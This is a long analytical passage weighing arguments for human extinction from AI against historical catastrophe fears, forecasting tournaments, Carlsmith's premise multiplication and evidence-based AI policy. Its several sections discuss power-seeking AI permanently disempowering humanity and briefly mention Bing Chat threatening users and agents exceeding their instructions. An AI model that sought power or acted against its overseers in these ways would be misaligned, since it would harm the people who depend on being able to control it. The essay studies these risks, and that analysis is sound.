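Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that it would make microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. Several unlikely things would have to be true for this to happen. For the collider to make black holes at all, space would need extra dimensions that make gravity very strong at short distances. Stephen Hawking's prediction that black holes evaporate would also have to be wrong, since it implies that one that small would vanish in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

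The usual reassurance about the LHC was that cosmic rays strike the Earth with more energy than the collider can produce, and the Earth is still here. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, found a gap in this argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving at almost the speed of light. If it had an electric charge, the Earth or the Sun would stop it, but a neutral one would pass straight through both. A black hole made by the collider might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it.

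To close the gap, the two physicists looked at white dwarfs, dead stars so dense that they could stop even a fast, neutral black hole. Their argument depends on the distance over which gravity would be stronger than normal. If this distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every distance.

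Giddings and Mangano assumed that black holes would grow at the fastest plausible rate in the Earth and the slowest in the stars. When the physicist R. Plaga argued that a different kind of black hole might still be dangerous, they replied in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008). The LHC went ahead, and nobody has found a microscopic black hole in its data.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

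An expert who calculates a tiny risk has really calculated the risk on the assumption that the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues therefore split the total into two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report gives the risk as one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be one in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million. That is a hundred times the figure in the report, so it makes up nearly all of the total risk. If the risk given a flaw were one in 1,000 instead, as in the example that Ord and colleagues use, the total would be about one in a million. The result therefore depends heavily on the risk given a flaw, which nobody knows how to estimate.

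Flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. They distinguish flaws in the theory, the model and the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was incomplete because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The Castle Bravo physicists knew the relevant theory but left something out of their model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another required metric ones.

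Physicists had already made such a mistake about colliders. The safety case for an earlier American machine relied partly on the Earth having survived so long. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that observers will always find that their own planet has survived, even in a universe where most planets do not. They corrected for this and still found the risk to be below one in a trillion per year, but by then the machine had been running for five years. The survival of old white dwarfs is better evidence, because people would still be here to notice if those stars were missing.

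An undetected flaw matters less when a conclusion rests on several independent arguments. Giddings and Mangano argue that black holes decay, that any stable ones would keep their charge and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, and that white dwarfs rule out the dangerous neutral ones. All three arguments would have to fail for the Earth to be in danger. Ord and colleagues praise this approach, but they did not think it justified switching on the LHC without more work on the chance of error. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once put the probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. At that level the first part of the formula is negligible, and the only thing worth discussing is whether the argument is right.

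The formula lowers very high estimates for the same reason that it raises those of critics who think extinction is practically impossible. Suppose an argument makes extinction from AI 95% likely if it is sound, but there is only a 40% chance that it is sound, and the risk is 5% otherwise. The total risk is then 41%, so someone as confident as Soares needs to be very sure that the argument is sound. An estimate in the middle, such as Hubinger's 10%, could move in either direction.

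### Self-replicating nanomachines

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. He warned, in a passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, that tough artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this scenario "grey goo". The machines would spread quickly because their number doubles with each round of copying, so one machine becomes 69 billion after 36 rounds if material and energy don't run out.

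Bacteria show that microscopic things can copy themselves, and Drexler still maintained in 2004 that no physical law forbids runaway replication. But nobody had built a working replicator to test, or designed one in enough detail to calculate how fast it could spread. His warning was about what might be possible, and gave no reason to expect that anyone would build one.

Drexler and Chris Phoenix later argued that nobody has an incentive to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require, because factories that do not copy themselves are simpler and more efficient. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) calls the scenario "an obsolete distraction" and worries more about what people might deliberately do with nanotechnology. He does not regret raising the risks, but he wishes he had chosen a duller name. In a later edition of *Engines of Creation*, he wrote that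 molecular manufacturing became a taboo subject in the United States for a decade because people had misread the book.

Drexler changed his view of the incentives to build self-replicating nanomachines, but not his view of the physics. Carlsmith's main doubt about premise 2 (there are strong incentives to build the systems) is similar, since collections of specialised tools might do most of the work of strategic planners and so weaken the incentive to build them. But companies stand to make money from capable agents and are already building them, whereas nobody was selling self-replicating nanomachines in 1986. Critics of the AI argument therefore cannot assume that the danger will disappear for lack of incentive.

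### How the AI argument compares

The five theories differ in whether they used laws confirmed elsewhere, whether they gave quantities, and whether parts of them were testable.

| Theory | Confirmed laws | Quantities | Parts open to testing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning atmosphere | Physics of radiation and nuclear collisions | Ratio of energy lost to energy gained | Reaction rates | The air did not ignite |
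| Ozone loss | Chemistry of gases and light | Reaction rates and lifetimes of CFCs | Nearly every step | Ozone fell, and unexpectedly fast over Antarctica |
| Nuclear winter | Physics of sunlight, dust and smoke | Cooling in degrees | Volcanic cooling, height of smoke from large fires | No nuclear war, and models still disagree |
| Collider black holes | Well-tested physics, applied to speculative extra dimensions | Growth times | Ages of white dwarfs | Nobody has found a black hole in LHC data |
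| Grey goo | Consistent with known physics, but no working design | Arithmetic of doubling | Very little | Drexler withdrew the emphasis |
| AI extinction | None that links training to goals | Mostly personal probabilities | Parts of premises 1 to 4 | Unknown |

The AI argument is weakest in its support from confirmed laws. The physicists who studied the atmosphere could use radiation formulas that experiments had confirmed in other settings. No comparable formula predicts which goals a system will acquire from its training. The theorems of Turner and colleagues do not provide one, because they start from assumptions about goals. The known relationship between computing power and performance helps support premise 1 (highly capable planning systems become possible), but it does not predict those systems' goals.

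It also does poorly on quantities. Hubinger's 10% is a degree of belief, whereas Molina and Rowland calculated a lifetime of 40 to 150 years for CFCs from measured rates and an explicit model of how air mixes. Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, the hypothesis that almost any goal would kill everyone if an agent pursued it far enough, includes no figure for how far that is. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues of how strongly AI speeds up its own development is closer to the chemists' calculation, but it doesn't measure the danger.

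The argument does better on testing, because researchers can study how training shapes behaviour (premise 3) and whether agents seek power in unintended ways (premise 4). Here it resembles nuclear winter more than grey goo. The volcanic data confirmed that dust cools the Earth by roughly the predicted amount, but could not show how much smoke would rise from burning cities. The attack on Hugging Face is similarly limited as evidence about far more capable agents. Premise 7 (disempowerment ends in everyone's death) has no tested part as substantial as the cooling effect of dust.

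Critics of AI extinction risk gain little support from the fact that nuclear tests did not ignite the atmosphere and colliders did not create black holes. In both cases, physicists assumed the worst at nearly every step and still calculated that the experiment was safe. No AI company has a comparable calculation for a system much more capable than people. The lack of one does not show that the risk is high. But the collider debate was about whether a tiny probability was really that tiny, while *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes the probabilities people claim for disaster from AI as "very far from tiny".

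### Which cases people remember

Five famous cases cannot show how often theories of catastrophe come true. A defender of the AI argument can cite ozone, where the theorists were right and early action helped, and a critic can cite grey goo or the Kuwaiti smoke. Both are choosing from cases that became famous, usually because the prediction was frightening, the dispute was bitter or the outcome was dramatic. A chemist's suspicion that a new compound is a global threat gets little attention if it is quickly disproved.

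A warning is also hard to judge when people act on it and prevent the harm. If governments had banned CFCs completely in 1975, the ozone hole might never have opened, and people might now remember Molina and Rowland as alarmists. Predictions of nuclear winter will be similarly hard to judge as long as nobody starts a large nuclear war.

A fairer sample would need a selection rule fixed before anyone looked at the outcomes, such as including every article in Nature or Science between 1950 and 2000 that predicted a global disaster from a technology. The compiler would then record which predictions failed, which came true and which described disasters that people prevented. Anyone who uses failed predictions of doom as a reference class for AI needs such a list too. Even a complete list could not show how often predictions of human extinction come true, because no one would be alive to record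 a correct one.

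## Probabilities without a track record, and how much proof action needs

A probability can come from past frequencies, from a model that people accept or from someone's personal judgement. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from how often similar drivers have accidents, and it would get a slightly different figure if it grouped drivers by age instead of by city. Astronomers combine frequencies with a model to estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact. They can extrapolate from thousands of recorded small impacts to larger, rarer ones, and calculate roughly how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

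Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement. Such a figure can be useful even if the person can't fully explain it, because some forecasters have long records of being right, but nobody has such a record on human extinction.

### The case against the estimates

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that all three sources fail for AI. They find no suitable reference class. The proposed ones, which include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, don't help predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree. Greece's possible exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015, but forecasters could compare it with other failed negotiations or with countries leaving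 other international agreements. They think human extinction from AI is much further from anything in the historical record.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a forecasting model can make up for the missing track record, because the main unknowns are technological progress and how people will govern it. Some forecasters estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method far less reliable than the physics used to predict asteroid impacts, and it doesn't address loss of control.

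That leaves personal judgements, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a good record in other fields is very little evidence of how someone handles rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event. One reports it exactly, and the other never gives a figure below 1%, so could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

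Those numbers are so large because the forecasts are spread evenly, which leaves the two forecasters disagreeing about only one event in a hundred. A test made up of rare events would be much quicker. If someone gave each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and none happened, we would have reason to doubt the figures, because there would be only about a 5% chance of that result if they were right. But a good record on coups and earthquakes would still be weak evidence of good judgement about AI.

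Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Among those who work on AI safety, a high "p(doom)", meaning a person's probability of catastrophe from AI, can become a way to show commitment. In most fields, forecasters would eventually correct a shared bias like this by comparing their predictions with what happened. Election forecasters who all favoured incumbents, for example, would notice the bias after a few elections.

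They think a state that restricts people's freedom owes those people an explanation, unlike someone who gives odds on a horse race, and should not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise.

### Acting without a number

A government that rejects every estimate still has to decide what to do. If it leaves the rules as they are, it makes an implicit judgement about probability, because it is acting as though the risk were too small, or the available policies too ineffective, to justify changing them.

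Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgements themselves. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they said this was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which would put an optimist's figure at roughly 0.015%. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a forecast about an unprecedented event with no track record behind it. One reader of the essay raised this objection, asking whether uncertainty doesn't apply to both sides of the argument.

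They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This is a reasonable political principle, and it explains why a ban needs more support than doing nothing. But it doesn't make the risk smaller, and it has less force against policies that restrict little.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, try to move the burden of proof the other way. They name four ways in which humanity could survive:

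- science never produces extremely powerful AI
- people ban it
- its goals keep it from destroying us
- people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems

They argue that anyone confident of survival should say which of these will happen and how, given the obstacles. A ban, for example, would need worldwide agreement, although each country would gain from breaking it. They think ruling out any significant risk requires unreasonable confidence in these stories.

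Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so if each has a 68% chance of working after the others have failed, the risk is about 1% (0.32⁴). For a risk of 0.1%, each needs a chance of about 82%. Even 68%, which doesn't seem unreasonable for someone optimistic about all four, has to hold after the others have failed, and a world that has failed to ban or align dangerous AI may not be good at detecting it. The risk that Cappelen and colleagues estimate should be higher than the risk of extinction this century, because it covers a few thousand years and they also count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction.

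Writing down a number instead of "very unlikely" at least lets people check whether their beliefs are consistent. Suppose someone puts extinction at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI cyberattack that shuts down a country's power grid. If the attack happens, their estimate of extinction can't consistently rise above one in 10,000, because the original figure already included every future in which extinction follows such an attack. If they would become far more worried than that, their one in a million was too low.

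### Carlsmith's multiplication

In 2021, Carlsmith gave a probability for each of his six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true. He called these probabilities unstable and asked readers to hold them lightly, but preferred them to a phrase like "significant risk" because they make it easier to see where people disagree.

| Premise | His figure | What mainly lies behind it | Chance that all hold so far |
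|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable planning systems become possible | 65% | His forecast of AI progress up to 2070 | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | Planning is useful, though specialised tools might do most of the work | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | Controlling goals is hard, but training against visible power-seeking might go a long way | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power with high impact | 65% | Careless developers will take risks, though early failures should prompt a response | 14% |
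| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | A trillion dollars of damage is still far short of this | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | He had not thought about it very much | 5.1% |

Small changes in the inputs change the result a great deal. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five figures raises the result from about 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8%. Most people could not say whether their confidence in premise 3 is 40% or 50%, so a disagreement between 2% and 12% may come from differences that neither side could defend. With Carlsmith's own low and high figures, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10%, partly depending on his mood.

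Progress in AI raises the total less than one might expect. Increasing premise 1 from 65% to 95% and leaving the others unchanged gives a total of only 7.5%. To reach the 10% that Carlsmith later adopted, someone would also have to become more pessimistic about at least one other premise.

His figure is also not an estimate of extinction risk. To estimate that, we drop premise 6 and multiply 5.4% by the chance that disempowerment ends in everyone's death (premise 7), for which he gives no number. If that chance is 50%, the risk of extinction by this route is 2.7%, and if it is 10%, the risk is about 0.5%.

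The multiplication is correct only if each figure really does assume the premises before it, which is hard to imagine fully. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI is very hard to control. If it is, premises 3, 4 and 5 each have a 90% chance of being true, and if it isn't, they each have a 10% chance. Considered separately, each premise is 42% likely, and multiplying 42% by itself three times gives about 7%. But the three tend to be true or false together, and the correct answer is 29%:

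0.4 × 0.9³ + 0.6 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.29

Ignoring the connection understates the risk by a factor of four in this example. A connection can also lower the risk, for instance if the damage in premise 4 frightens governments into action.

Another bias Carlsmith mentions is that people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. An argument with ten premises at 90% each comes out at 35%, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the total whether or not the steps are doubtful. He therefore reworked his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is only a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

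The 5% product also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that doesn't fit his premises exactly, and he doesn't count cases where people use AI to cause a catastrophe. If all the other routes together had a 3% chance in the futures where his argument fails, the total would be about 8%. So 5% is a lower bound on the risk from AI if his six figures are right, but they may be wrong.

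He had two doubts about the exercise. The argument describes a very specific future, and he thinks visions like that are usually wrong. He also talked about the subject mostly with friends and colleagues who were already worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts in his figures, but there is no accepted way to do so.

In his contest essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates reaches an estimate of about 1.6% by accounting for the uncertainty in each factor. He argues that an average is misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. He may be right, but the average still matters to anyone who has to act before finding out which world we are in. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, they face a risk of about 5%. The wide spread is mostly a reason to find out which it is.

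### What forecasting tournaments have shown

The largest forecasting tournament on existential risk was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events such as elections and wars. They argued with one another for months and could earn money by being accurate and persuasive.

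The AI experts' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more. Few people changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this the best exercise of its kind, but when they read the participants' written reasons, they found ordinary speculation instead of quantitative models. One example was the idea that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to help its computers run faster.

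Nobody can score those forecasts before 2100. The organisers partly addressed this by rewarding people for predicting what other forecasters would say. The method has worked in some other settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies, but Narayanan and Kapoor worry that when forecasters have no evidence to draw on, it encourages them to copy the published median.

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

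| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters and the AI experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. This weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations. They wrote in 2024 that anyone who does use these estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because experts tend to forecast worse.

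Four results on AI tests are not enough to conclude that the AI experts are right about extinction. The results are not independent, since the same general progress in language models was behind most of them. Experts in other fields were too optimistic about technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Experts may simply expect their own fields to move fast, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

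Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Taking the median of many forecasts also improved accuracy a great deal, but even the medians did not beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. Many of the questions were about slow changes or unlikely events that did not happen, which favors simple rules.

The institute had hoped to find out whether accurate forecasters are more or less worried than others, but it found no significant correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risks. This doesn't show that accurate and inaccurate forecasters are equally right about extinction, because 38 questions may be too few to separate skill from luck, and skill at predicting test scores may have little to do with skill at predicting disasters.

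Accuracy over a few years can support a forecaster's judgement about how fast AI will improve, which bears on premise 1. Someone who gave AI a 2% chance of winning that gold medal by 2025 should probably expect faster progress from now on. But the medal is not evidence about what a powerful system would want, whether people could stop it, or whether anyone would survive (premises 3, 5 and 7). The questions due in 2030 have the same limitation. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would count against the superforecasters' judgement about AI progress, but they could still be right that humanity will survive.

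Surveys of researchers are larger but less demanding, since respondents don't have to defend their answers. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was 5% for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 10% when the question specified that this would happen because people could not control AI. Different people answered each version, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves, but the second median should not be higher, because the second question describes a special case of the same event. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey, and think that governments should ignore averages of this kind.

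### How sure is sure enough

Anyone who calls the evidence for extinction risk insufficient needs to say what it is insufficient for. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of accepting a false hypothesis, or rejecting a true one, inductive risk.

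Richard Jeffrey replied a few years later that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this objection. He argued that a scientist still has to accept that the probability is, say, 5%, and could be wrong about that too.

Heather Douglas, another philosopher, argued in 2000 that such decisions come up throughout research. In one of her examples, pathologists looked at the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours raises more false alarms but misses fewer real dangers. People who read the records of AI agents face a similar choice when an action might be deceptive or just confused.

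Douglas argues that values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but must not count as evidence themselves. Extinction would be terrible, which is a reason to act on a smaller probability but not to think the probability is larger.

A simple rule connects the probability with the decision. If a precaution costs C and would avoid a loss of A should the danger turn out to be real, it is worth taking when

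*p* > C / A

where *p* is the probability of the danger. Suppose a fruit grower can heat an orchard overnight for £2,000, and the heaters would save £20,000 worth of fruit if there were a frost. The grower should light them whenever the chance of frost is above 10%. On most such nights there will be no frost, and lighting the heaters will still have been the right decision.

The same belief about AI can therefore justify one policy and not another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. A rule that makes companies report incidents costs $1 billion and would prevent one catastrophe in a thousand, so the avoidable loss is $100 billion and the threshold is 1%. A long halt to AI development costs $20 trillion and would prevent half of all catastrophes, so the avoidable loss is $50 trillion and the threshold is 40%. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's 5% should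 support the reporting rule and oppose the halt. A doctoral researcher who models AI risk recommends, in a comment on Marcus's newsletter, starting with thresholds like these because p(doom) matters only in relation to particular decisions.

The hardest figure to estimate is the avoidable loss. A probability of catastrophe does not include how much a given policy would reduce it. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that for asteroids we can estimate the risk if people do nothing, then ask how much a defence would reduce it. With AI there is no obvious "do nothing" case, because companies already work on controlling their systems to sell them. The reader concludes that probabilities are useless for AI policy, which goes too far, because forecasters can give one estimate for a world with a particular law and another for a world without it. Those estimates would be at least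 as uncertain as p(doom), but the difference between them would be an estimate of how much the law changes the risk.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The thresholds also depend on how bad extinction would be. If the catastrophe in the example were a hundred times as bad, the threshold for the reporting rule would fall to 0.01% and the threshold for the halt to 0.4%, which is close to the median superforecaster's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI. Some people also count the loss of everyone who might otherwise have lived, which can lower the thresholds almost without limit.

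At that point the rule starts to have absurd implications. If the future could hold 10¹⁶ people and we value each life at $1 million, their lives are worth $10²² in total. Spending $10 billion to save them all is then worthwhile if the danger has more than a one in a trillion chance of being real. The same reasoning would justify spending $10 billion to shut down our radio telescopes if there were slightly more than a one in a trillion chance that they will attract murderous aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell makes it rational to believe in God.

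No one can tell a chance of one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion, so the answer would depend on a made-up number. Perhaps the telescopes have a one in a trillion chance of giving us a warning that saves us, but the precaution might also cause the disaster it is supposed to prevent. When the probabilities are this small, we usually have no idea which outcome is more likely, so we can't tell whether the avoidable loss is positive.

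Philosophers have not agreed on a solution. Ignoring every probability below some cut-off avoids the absurd cases, but any cut-off is arbitrary, and a large danger can be split into many small ones that each fall below it. Capping how bad any outcome can be has a similar problem.

The objection works against anyone who says that even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction should override everything else, but it doesn't apply to the estimates people actually give for AI. With 8.3 billion people alive, even the superforecasters' 0.38% implies about 32 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. A policy that removed a hundredth of that risk would save more than 300,000 lives in expectation. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that 0.38% is itself a guess, and that the true figure might be one in a million. But that reply is about how large the probability is, which is a separate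 question from the Pascal objection.

### Evidence before policy, or policy to get evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks is slow to arrive and hard to assess. Governments may lock in policies that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

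In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues stress the danger of acting too early. They wrote in September 2024, during the dispute over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that month. They say that "highly committal" policy should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because a law based on a poor understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. They want research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. They also propose a blueprint that sets out in advance which policy should follow if a model shows a certain capability or causes a certain harm, which could help people who disagree about what will happen agree on how to respond.

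Marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond existing tools, is a sensible measure for a terrorist who might use a chatbot instead of a library. It is less useful for the extinction argument, which concerns AI that seeks power. Search engines have never done that, so all of that risk is marginal.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever becoming available. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Some harms are much harder to measure than others, and there is no data at all on unprecedented ones. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before exploding on its tenth, and that record had helped engineers disregard the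 warnings.

Casper and colleagues also warn that industries have used the demand for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 article had company ties that the article did not disclose.

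The history is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it doesn't show that the evidence about AI is strong. By 1965, researchers had many thousands of deaths to study and a great deal of evidence against tobacco, which the industry was trying to obscure. Nobody has comparable data on extinction. The undisclosed ties are a fair reason to criticize the article, but they don't affect whether its argument is correct.

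Casper and colleagues' main proposal depends on distinguishing substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. Process regulation governs how developers do it, like a rule that food must carry a nutrition label. The authors accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to go ahead with process rules, because those rules produce the missing information. They list 15 goals for process regulation, including registration of the most advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, reports on serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

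They answer two objections. The first is that the paperwork would be a burden, and they reply that leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts. The second is that process rules would lead to stricter ones later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. These replies are mostly convincing, though they rely on regulators to interpret the information well, and a small company may find the paperwork harder than OpenAI does.

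The two camps agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also called for more transparency, incident reporting and possibly a register of capable models. Their phrase "highly committal" covers much the same laws as Casper and colleagues' term "substantive". In 2024 they didn't make clear whether governments should require these measures or just encourage them, which is what Casper and colleagues objected to. By 2025 Bommasani and several of his co-authors were urging governments to help produce evidence faster, and Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* reports that they also want policymakers to help scientists reach a consensus. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise asks for reporting systems that would generate evidence from the leading developers.

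The two sides could still disagree about what counts as evidence. Newsom wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and several members of Congress had complained that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also counts modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and comparison with historical cases as evidence, alongside observed harms. This seems right, since the governments that banned CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s relied on measured chemical reactions and a model, before anyone had observed an ozone hole. But not every model is good evidence. A theorem about agents with random goals is much further from the AI systems it is supposed to describe than the chemistry of chlorine was from the atmosphere.

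Process rules would help with some premises much more than others. Incident reports and outside tests could show whether safety methods keep up with more capable systems (premise 3) and how often deployed agents exceed their instructions (premise 4). After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let outside investigators in but excluded some of the most useful questions. A legal duty to answer them would have produced better evidence than its voluntary agreement did. No reporting rule will reveal whether people would survive after machines had taken control. A government that waits for evidence on that point has in effect decided never to act, so governments should base their decisions on the chance of losing control and treat extinction as one possible outcome of that loss.

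## When the argument may be dismissed without refuting a premise

Nobody has time to refute every argument for an alarming conclusion. Someone who can't find the mistake in a proof that 1 equals 2 still knows there is one, and most people delete emails about miracle investments without working out exactly what is wrong with them. So defenders of the extinction claim ask too much when they insist that anyone who rejects it must identify a false premise. But some reasons for dismissing an argument have no bearing on whether its conclusion is true.

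Critics dismiss the claim on at least five grounds, and each would have to show something different to lower the probability of extinction.

| Ground for dismissal | What it would have to show | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| A premise is false | The premise is improbable even if the earlier ones hold | Other routes to extinction |
| The conclusion is too improbable | There are better grounds for expecting survival than for accepting all the premises | The question of which premise fails |
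| This kind of argument is untrustworthy | Such arguments convince people about as often when they are wrong as when they are right | Whatever probability the person started with, and any direct observations |
| The speaker is untrustworthy | The speaker would give the same warning if there were no danger | Every premise that has support from someone else |
| Other problems matter more | Solving those problems would also reduce the risk of extinction | The whole argument, unless that can be shown |

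People often mix these grounds. Swoboda and colleagues quote Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who said in 2024 that the claim was very unlikely, that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values, and that the idea takes the focus away from more important things. Her remark about values challenges premise 3 (safe versions are much harder to build), but her complaint about focus would apply even if the danger were real.

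### From an absurd conclusion to a false premise

If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises must be false. Philosophers call reasoning this way, from a false conclusion to a false premise, a Moorean shift, after G. E. Moore, who answered sceptics about the external world by pointing out that he had a hand. He was surer that he had a hand than that the sceptics' premises were true, so he rejected the premises.

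A critic of the extinction claim can do the same without naming the faulty premise, but must still doubt at least one of the six premises. Someone who puts extinction by this route at 1% could give each premise a 46% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, which is a fairly ordinary level of doubt. Someone who puts it at one in a million would need to give each premise about 10% if the doubt were spread evenly. Since hardly anyone thinks premise 2 (there are strong incentives to build the systems) is that unlikely, at least one of the others would have to be below 10%.

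The shift also requires grounds for confidence as good as Moore's for believing he had a hand. Humans have survived for about 300,000 years, which is good evidence that volcanoes and asteroids rarely wipe out a species like ours. But it is little evidence about the risk from a machine that didn't exist during that time.

The feeling that a conclusion is absurd is not enough to dismiss an argument. *One Man's Modus Ponens*, an essay that collects many of these reversals, gives two examples from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. If the square root of 2 were a fraction, some whole number would have to be both even and odd, so mathematicians conclude that it isn't a fraction. If −1 has a square root, some number is neither positive, negative nor zero, which sounds just as absurd, but mathematicians accepted that number and found it very useful. Similarly, Einstein thought the "spooky action at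 a distance" implied by quantum mechanics showed that something was wrong with the theory, but experiments decades later found the effect.

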